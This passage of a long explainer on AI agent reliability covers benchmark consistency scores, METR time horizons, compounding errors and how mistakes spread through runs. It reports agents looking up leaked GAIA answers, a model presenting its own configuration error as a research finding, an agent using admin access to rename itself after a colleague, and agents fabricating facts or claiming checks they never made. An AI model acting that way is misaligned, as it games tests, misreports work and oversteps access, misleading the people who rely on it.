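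The group released a draft before the final paper, and several readers independently noticed a mistake in its formula for outcome consistency. The formula divided the variation among a task's five runs by the maximum possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. But it calculated the variation with a method meant for estimating a larger population from a sample, which made it 25% too large. For every task with mixed results, the ratio was therefore 1.25 and the formula replaced the negative result with zero, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times.

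The corrected formula, (2p − 1)², gives 0.36 for four successes out of five and 0.04 for three. The old formula could only understate agents' consistency, so the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave in *New Paper*, when they announced the draft, is too low. The tracker's corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

Five runs can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. The erratic agent would succeed five times in a row on 59% of its tasks by luck, and its average consistency score would be about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

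The second correction concerned cheating on GAIA. When Princeton audited its scaffold, it found three weaknesses:

- The answer to each question was in a file in a folder that the agent could open. The scaffold passed the agent only one part of the file, but nothing prevented it from reading the rest.
- The addresses of attached files included the name GAIA, which revealed that the task came from a well-known benchmark.
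- Copies of the answers were online. Because many of the questions require web browsing, an agent could go straight to a copy, and the group found many cases in which one did.

The group removed the answers from the file and the name from the addresses, and blocked the common websites that host GAIA. It also fixed faults that had made the test harder than it should have been, such as a missing component that caused every task with an Excel file to fail. GAIA scores from before and after these changes are hard to compare, because the leaks would have raised the old scores and the faults would have lowered them.

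Leaked answers distort measurements of reliability as well as accuracy. An agent that looks up the answer gets the same result every time, so it appears consistent on a question it may not be able to solve.

A grader can also score false work as highly as correct work. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, a test in which agents collect trade records from a faulty data service. The original scoring program gave invented records 0.987, the same score as correct ones, because it checked their format but did not compare them with the true data. An agent that invented its data every time could have looked both capable and reliable.

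### The 2026 models and the ones still missing

The final version added four models from 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability did not rise at nearly the same rate. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 shows how much its results depend on the kind of task:

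| GPT-5.5 | GAIA | τ-bench (cleaned) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Consistency has the largest gap of any reliability dimension. A customer-service agent has few tools and a fixed policy, while GAIA's open-ended questions can be approached in many more ways, with more ways to fail. A good score for handling refunds is therefore weak evidence of how reliably an agent does web research.

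The tracker doesn't include Claude Opus 4.8, which the group had not had a chance to test. It also leaves out later models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Its results cover the models of mid-2026, and the newest ones may have narrowed the gap.

It does not test finished products either. The group used one scaffold for GAIA and another for τ-bench and changed only the model inside, so the differences between agents on a benchmark come from their models. A product such as Manus might do better with the same model if its scaffold checks results, or worse if its scaffold loses information. Rabanser and colleagues say that other scaffolds could produce quite different reliability profiles. Zhang and colleagues found that switching among τ-bench's four built-in scaffolds changed a single model's score by up to 0.267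 and affected which models scored higher than others.

Their work on ComtradeBench also measures the worst result across many versions of a task, which the Princeton study does not. After they fixed the scoring and left all the important decisions to the model, GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by average score, but its worst score was zero. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, never scored below 0.787. A company that has to repair the damage from a bad run may care more about the worst score than the average.

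### Could high accuracy make reliability irrelevant?

An agent that almost never fails can't be very inconsistent. If every task has a 99% chance of success, pass^8 is 92%, and at 99.9% it is above 99%. Developers might therefore make agents reliable just by continuing to raise accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues considered this objection when they announced the draft. They think that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they don't trust a straight-line projection of their results, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years.

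The threshold may be right for high-stakes work, but it is a judgement and should vary with the task. An error rate of one in a hundred could be acceptable for spreadsheets a baker uses to compare cake boxes, but not for bank transfers. The threshold also depends on who sees the result before it takes effect. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer usually reviews what they write.

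### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmarks can also overstate capability if they pass work that an employer would send back. To test this, the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data center research and experiment planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

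Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, which does not mean that they completed 65% of the tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that Epoch would have rejected the work or asked for revisions on every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it. The models may also have met mostly the easier requirements.

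An agent's failure can look like an experimental result. While running an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do, which would have misled a reader who didn't check the settings.

In November, Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. The two newer models lead Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record.

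These tests use one organization's tasks and standards. The October round included only one attempt per task, which is too few to show whether an agent performs consistently. The tests do show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of what an employer expects from its staff.

Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

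## How small error rates add up over many steps

Epoch AI now trusts a model with a single chart, but it would not have accepted the results of any longer job it tested. Longer jobs go worse partly because a small chance of error at each step adds up over many steps.

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its *step accuracy*. If the steps don't affect each other, the chance of completing an n-step task without a mistake is pⁿ. An agent with 99% step accuracy gets through 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but through 100 steps only about 37% of the time.

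The same formula gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and solving for n gives n = ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50% success rate, the longest task is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps, at 99% step accuracy and about 693 steps at 99.9%.

| Step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 99% success |
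|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

An average Manus task takes about 50 tool calls. An agent that gets each call right 99% of the time would complete all 50 without a mistake 61% of the time. If it got each call right 99.9% of the time, that would rise to 95%.

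The last two columns differ by a factor of about 69 at every step accuracy. So an agent that can complete a 693-step task half the time can manage only 10 steps if it has to succeed 99 times out of 100.

### Doomed, or one decimal place away

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied this formula to the tokens in a language model's answer rather than to an agent's steps. If each token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and later tokens cannot bring it back, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. LeCun thought this problem could not be fixed without a major redesign, because a language model picks each token based on the ones before it.

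The same formula also shows that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly extend the tasks a model can do. When mistakes are rare, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% on a test of single steps can do tasks ten times as long, though the gain of less than one percentage point might look like stalled progress.

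The algebra is the same in both cases. LeCun's conclusion also depends on the error rate being constant and every mistake being fatal, and neither assumption has held up well. Under those assumptions, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and reaches the right answer half the time would need an error rate below 0.007% per token. Reasoning models now routinely perform this well. Their fatal errors may be that rare, but it seems more likely that they make many mistakes and later correct some of them.

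### What the formula assumes

The formula pⁿ rests on four premises:

- **Every step must succeed.** Some steps don't matter. If the cake-box agent runs a search it didn't need and gets useless results, the spreadsheet is no worse.
- **Step accuracy is constant.** Steps clearly differ in difficulty, though this alone changes little when mistakes are rare. Ten steps at 99% give 90.4%, while nine perfect steps and one at 90% give 90%. It matters more if accuracy falls as a run gets longer, which can happen when a model reads its own earlier mistakes.
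- **Errors are independent.** A mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely.
- **Nothing is repaired.** In the baker's run, the agent failed to open a price page and used the PDF catalogue instead. If an agent repaired nine out of ten mistakes, a step accuracy of 99% would work like 99.9%, and success over 100 steps would rise from 37% to 90%.

The premise about independence is the easiest to get wrong, because people often assume that related errors must make long runs worse.

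### Correlated errors can help

An agent that misunderstands the baker's request at step 2 will probably get steps 3 and 4 wrong too. For a given step accuracy, errors that cluster like this leave more tasks free of mistakes than unrelated errors would.

An agent that gets each of two steps right 90% of the time will get both right 81% of the time if the errors are independent. If the errors are perfectly correlated, it gets both right 90% of the time, because it makes just as many mistakes but they fall in the same runs. In the worst case, the two errors never occur in the same run, and it gets both right 80% of the time.

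If an agent's success rate on each step, p, is 99%, its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right depends on how its errors are correlated. The chance is 99% if they are perfectly correlated, 37% if they are independent, and zero if every run contains exactly one mistake. As long as an agent that has made no mistakes so far has at least a probability p of getting the next step right, its chance of n successes in a row is at least pⁿ.

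Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that if steps fail with probability ε and the failures have a positive correlation ρ, the chance of failing a task of n steps grows at least in proportion to ε·e^(ρn). They call this exponentially worse than if failures were independent. This cannot be right for long tasks, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Correlation increases the variance in the number of mistakes per run but doesn't change the average, so if some runs have more mistakes, others have fewer. Khanal and colleagues start their derivation from the increased variance, but wrongly infer that fewer runs will be free of mistakes. In the two-step example with perfect correlation, their formula gives at most a 75% chance of two successes, when the true figure is 90%.

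Khanal and colleagues report data from ten open models that attempted 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They group the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours, and treat medium tasks as twice as long as short ones and long tasks as four times as long. If errors were independent, a model with a success rate of p on short tasks would have a rate of p² on medium tasks and p⁴ on long ones. This predicts that Qwen3 30B would succeed on 33% of long tasks, but the actual rate was 22%. For Mistral Nemo on medium tasks, the predicted rate was 29% and the actual rate was 12%.

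Those two are not typical of the overall results. On medium tasks, six of the ten models did worse than p². On long tasks, eight of the ten did better than p⁴, and Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model succeeded on 63% where the formula gives 30%. Average success fell quickly from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones, then levelled off at 51% on long tasks and 52% on the longest, which is close to the opposite of an exponential collapse.

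Khanal and colleagues also found that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before finishing even the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign of correlated errors. But a run that fails at its first subtask has had little time for errors to accumulate, so a simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

If every step has to succeed, the first mistake fails the run, and later errors can't make the result worse. Persistent errors do harm when mistakes can be repaired, because an agent that stays confused is less likely to repair them. This mechanism differs from the one in the paper's derivation.

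### From steps to hours of human work

Few benchmarks score every step of a run, so most evidence about long tasks measures length by the time a person needs. The best-known figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time, and the task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% *time horizon*. This measures the difficulty of the task rather than the agent's running time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

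METR's first set of results, in March 2025, raised the question of why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a sixteen-hour one, which might be just two eight-hour tasks in a row. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, answered it using survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that each agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that its chance of failing, given no failure so far, is the same for every minute of work the task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one eight-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing two in a row.

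This is the pⁿ formula with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50% horizon, success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), so T works like a half-life. The predicted success rate for an hour's task is the same whether it is counted as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 32%, of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is reasonably close given how noisy the data were.

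Ord presented a constant failure rate as a simple starting assumption and said it fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, but didn't test this formally. Ord also noticed that people didn't follow this pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

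### Ord's change of mind

Gus Hamilton tested the assumption in January 2026 by fitting a Weibull curve, which is commonly used in survival analysis when the hazard may change over time. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula, so that the probability of success becomes 2^(−(t/T)^k). The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls over time when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out.

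Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, and most were near 0.6. At that value, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the task length doubles. In February, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that he had changed his mind because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number will always fit at least as well.

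Newer models had a lower hazard at every length, but their k had hardly changed. For people k was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to resemble people more closely, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Its k was similar to that of the other agents, which Ord found puzzling.

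GPT-5 shows the same kind of gap. Its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures relayed by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Calculated from the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes with a constant hazard and 21 minutes with k = 0.6. This is only a rough check, because METR derives both horizons from a single fitted curve.

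### Longer tasks may simply be harder

Jacob Hilton suggested that agents fail more often on longer tasks because these have more subtasks, and so are more likely to include one that is too hard for the agent. In this explanation, errors don't build up. In Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, the task gets a set of random numbers, one for each unit of its length, and the agent gets a set whose size depends on its ability. The agent succeeds if it has the highest number.

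Every number drawn is equally likely to be the highest, so if the agent draws a numbers and the task draws b, the agent's chance of success is a / (a + b). At the 50% horizon, a and b are equal. On a task twice as long, the agent's chance is one in three, compared with one in four under a constant hazard.

This predicts both the S-shape of METR's curves and their steepness, which should be 1 in suitable units. Hilton calculated the steepness for 14 models and found values from 0.71 to 1.13. Most were a little below 1, as expected if human completion times are a noisy measure of task length. The value for people was 0.56.

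Hilton said that neither account is complete. The constant-hazard account leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and the highest-number account leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one. Ord replied that a more natural version would have the agent face a series of challenges of varying difficulty and multiply together its chances of succeeding at each. That seems the most realistic of the three, though METR's data are probably too noisy to determine its details.

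If an agent's long runs fail because of many small slips, the company building it might catch them with checks in the scaffold, but it may need a better model if the runs fail because the current model can't do one of the subtasks.

### What a ten-hour horizon means at 99%

All of these curves agree in the middle, where METR has most of its useful data. They disagree about short tasks that an agent almost always gets right. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is exactly ten hours:

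| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Hilton's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | half a minute | 6 minutes |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Success at 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success at 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |

If the hazard is constant and the 50% horizon is ten hours, the 99% horizon is ten hours × ln(0.99) / ln(0.5), or 8.7 minutes. If k = 0.6, the ratio of logarithms is raised to the power 1/0.6, which reduces it from about 1/69 to about 1/1,160 and shortens the 99% horizon to 31 seconds.

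The curves all cross at ten hours, the 50% horizon. Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard means the agent succeeds more often on tasks longer than that but less often on shorter ones, because more of the risk comes early. An airline that wants an agent to handle refunds correctly 99 times out of 100 would be much worse off with the Weibull curve, even though the agent's 50% horizon is the same.

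The half-minute figure also depends heavily on k, and becomes three minutes at k = 0.8. Ord reports that METR's type of curve, which Hilton's account also produces, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord still slightly favours the Weibull as more plausible, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### A falling hazard without an improving agent

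METR's horizon data record whether runs succeeded on tasks of different lengths, not how many minutes of human work an agent got through before failing. The "hazard" is inferred by comparing short tasks with long ones, so k = 0.6 can't show that an agent makes fewer mistakes as it works through a task.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the hazard on each task never changes. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent fails 28% of all the tasks in the first hour. Of the tasks it hasn't failed after ten hours, it fails only 7% in the eleventh. The rate falls because the agent has already failed nearly all of the hard tasks by then, not because it has improved.

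Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original essay, and METR's results suggest it is real. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had been a coin flip, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. An agent at its 50% horizon is therefore partly steady and partly erratic, so a 50% horizon probably does not mean a 50% chance of success on any particular task.

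Human completion time is also an uneven measure of task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Several of the 99% estimates above also fall in this range. If success rates barely change across it, a tiny error in the measured success rate moves the 99% horizon a long way.

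Outside software, the time a task takes a person can fail to predict how well an agent will do it. In tests by Khanal and colleagues, document tasks that would take a person up to an hour sometimes needed only four to eight tool calls, and agents did almost as well on the longest document tasks as on the shortest. Human completion time was an equally poor predictor for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

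### METR's figures for November 2026

Horizons have grown very fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, but the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. Applied to these agents, LeCun's formula implies an error rate that has been halving several times a year.

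The update also reports weaker results on work that is harder to score, which the 27-hour figure does not describe. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

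For an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success, the 99% horizon would be about 23 minutes with a constant hazard and under a minute and a half with k = 0.6. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months and the curve kept its shape, agents would reach a full eight-hour day at 99% in about 16 months with a constant hazard and about two and a half years with k = 0.6. The more pessimistic curve would therefore delay long, reliable runs by a little over a year compared with a constant hazard, and by longer if progress slows.

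The time horizons used in these calculations are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite METR used at the time had few very long tasks, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, estimating the others. The new suite adds longer tasks, but the human times are still a source of uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in the human times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

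METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same speed. That is reasonable, but similar growth doesn't show how far the 99% horizon is below the 50% one. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would depend much more on how METR handles faulty tasks. An agent with a 99% success rate fails only one task in a hundred, so one faulty task in a hundred could account for all of its failures.

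The number of tasks needed is also a serious obstacle. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 successes without a failure, because an agent with a success rate of exactly 99% would do that by luck about 5% of the time. Fithian analysed fewer than 299 tasks in total, and a test of that size would establish the agent's reliability for only one task length.

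*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) maps 1,547 papers on long-running agents and still lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict the agents' reliability. A company that needs a 99% figure therefore has to measure it on its own work. The 299 successes have to come from different tasks of the kind its customers will send, because repeating one easy task 299 times would show only that the agent can do that task.

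## How one mistake spreads through a run

Suppose the baker's agent records the price of a hundred boxes as the price of one. The formula pⁿ counts this as one failed step, but the agent has saved the wrong price in a memory file, and it reads and builds on that price in later steps. When the scaffold clears old page text to save room, it also removes the page that showed the right price.

In failed runs, the agent often forms a wrong *belief*, meaning a false statement that it takes for granted in its later actions. The belief stays in the context window or a file, and the agent may reuse it many times before anything visibly fails.

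### A wrong folder and a renamed colleague

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent running GPT-5 that had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose changes the program Git tracks. At step 2, the agent ran a command to enter the repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. Those steps ran normally, so no error appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work in Git and learned that it was not in a repository.

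In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) retell a case from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user management page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the agent had copied nothing and its account still had the wrong name.

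The agent wrongly believed it had asked Alex a question, so it waited, which would have been sensible if it had asked. It never checked, although the record contained two observations that showed what had happened.

### The running-sum experiment

When an agent fails in a real run, it is hard to tell whether it had a bad plan, lacked knowledge or slipped while carrying out a good plan. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates slips in execution with a task that supplies both the plan and the knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that assigns whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. At each step it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

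A step counts as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if an earlier mistake made that total wrong. For example, if the total should be 40 but the model has reported 30, and the next word is worth 5, then 35 is a correct step. So if step accuracy falls during a run, the model is making new mistakes more often.

The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect at the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake. A model with the same accuracy at every step would get that result if its accuracy were about 95%. Qwen3-32B started well above that, so its accuracy fell as the run went on.

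Accuracy could have fallen because of the record's length or its contents. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at step 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than at the first step, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. A model makes more mistakes after reading its own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

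Three larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at step 100 when the history was correct, but were less accurate when it contained planted errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how language models are trained. Much of the training consists of predicting the likeliest continuation of a text, and the likeliest continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors. The same tendency helps a model pick up a format from a few examples in its instructions.

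When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, they were about as accurate at step 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. This may be because their further training rewarded right answers rather than likely text. It may also be because the scaffold drops old reasoning from the record, so the model thinks about each step afresh. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals, which suggests they went back to the words instead.

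Reasoning also let models do far more in one go. Sinha and colleagues gave each model a list of words all at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which answered without any written reasoning, could not handle more than six. Suppliers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are out of date, but the size of the gap between answering directly and reasoning first is still informative.

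Unlike most work that people give to agents, a running sum has one correct path and no chance to go back and fix an error. Sinha and colleagues therefore also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a benchmark of household tasks. This evidence is much weaker than the experiment, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its own record or may simply not know how to do that part of the task.

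### Reasoning helps less when the model needs its earlier work

A later experiment found that reasoning models are not immune. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 of them hard problems in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, either alone or with one or two failed attempts to read first. The failed attempts came from other runs, often of other models, and the instructions told the model to check them before writing its own solution. These are the results for 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 tries at each:

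| Model | No failed attempt | One failed attempt | Two failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% |

After seeing a failed attempt at a problem, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only a few points of accuracy on one competition and none on some of the others. The smaller open models lost a great deal. Telling a model that the attempt was wrong did not restore its accuracy. In a puzzle whose solutions can be compared as diagrams, the models' new solutions resembled the failed attempt more closely than did solutions they wrote without seeing it.

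The Qwen3 family did well in one experiment and badly in the other, probably because the tasks use the record differently. A model can keep a running sum without looking at its old totals because the words are all still there, but it has to read a failed proof to check it. Agents do both kinds of work, but building a spreadsheet from its own notes is closer to checking a proof, because the agent has to work from those notes.

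*Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar decline in seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In most tests, accuracy fell steadily as turns of bad context accumulated.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) seems at first to contradict Ji's advice to leave failed actions in the record. Gumaan showed six very small models a failed tool call and its error message, then measured how likely each was to write the same call next. Among four possible calls, the probability of choosing the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. Replacing the error message with a neutral reply produced most of the same effect, so the models were largely copying text they had just been shown.

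But when the models ran freely, deleting the failed call led to more exact repeats than leaving it in. If a model gets the same input as before and always picks its most likely output, it will make the same call again. Ji compared these two options, and Gumaan agrees with Ji on that comparison. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in commercial agents, so the copying may be much weaker in a product such as Manus.

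### Contrary evidence that agents didn't use

To find out where errors enter real runs, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failures of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different instructions pass work to each other. Most of the tasks were questions that required web research. For each failure, they looked for the earliest fault that led to it, then traced that fault's effects through the rest of the run.

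The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In the larger of the two collections, which supplied 88 of the 95 runs, the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 71 runs, the first thing to go wrong was the agents' understanding of the task, such as a plan, a list of facts or a belief about what a web page had shown. Bad decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the faults. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent stated a fact it had never obtained or claimed a check it had never carried out. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to a second agent, which acted on it.

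In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), agents had that evidence in their input but did not act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. In one of those 19, a checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

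An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan. No response completely removed the faulty belief. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and the agents ended up in a slightly different form of the same loop.

These figures describe only failed runs. If an agent notices contrary evidence and corrects its belief, the run is more likely to succeed and so be excluded from the sample. The 88% therefore doesn't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. Likewise, a collection of failed runs would contain few complete repairs even if agents made them often.

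The labels are also uncertain. Claude read each run once and filled in the record, and Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far people would agree with it. For 88 runs, they compared the step Claude chose with an earlier human judgement of the decisive mistake. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs. Claude's choice was earlier in 37 runs, which is expected because Claude was looking for the origin of the error and the human judges for the step that decided the outcome. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the underlying models are old, and a supplier's content filter cut some of the runs short.

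Zhao and colleagues compared 1,184 failed runs with 610 successful ones by coding agents, which used seven models in three scaffolds. Claude drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and made the final decision on every label. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but they did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of the failed runs.

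Part of that difference comes from the method. Zhao and colleagues end the recovery period at the point after which the agent never got back on track, so a failed run has fewer steps in which a response can count. Even so, the gap is large and supports the idea that unused evidence separates failures from successes. So does the leading cause of failure, an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer, which was the decisive error in 31% of the failed runs. One agent, for example, read "sudo: not found", a message that a program was missing, as proof that it lacked permission to create a folder.

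### Agents repair about half their errors

Mistakes are common in successful runs too. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful coding runs recovered from at least one error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operated websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help, usually within two or three steps. The recovery rate was 55% on the main set of computer tasks and 33% on a separate set of web tasks. Newer models may recover more often. On the computer tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%.

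Recovering from only some errors helped little. Agents completed 60% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, 18% of those on which they recovered from some, and 21% of those on which they recovered from none. One false belief left uncorrected can apparently ruin a result, however many other errors the agent fixes.

Duan and colleagues also report a result that seems to contradict self-conditioning. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 48% of other types. They suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time. A simpler explanation is that these agents had already shown they could fix that type of error, so a high rate is unsurprising even if they learned nothing. This result and the running-sum experiment can also both be true, because the first measures how often agents fix errors and the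 second measures how often models make them.

### HORIZON and the breaking point

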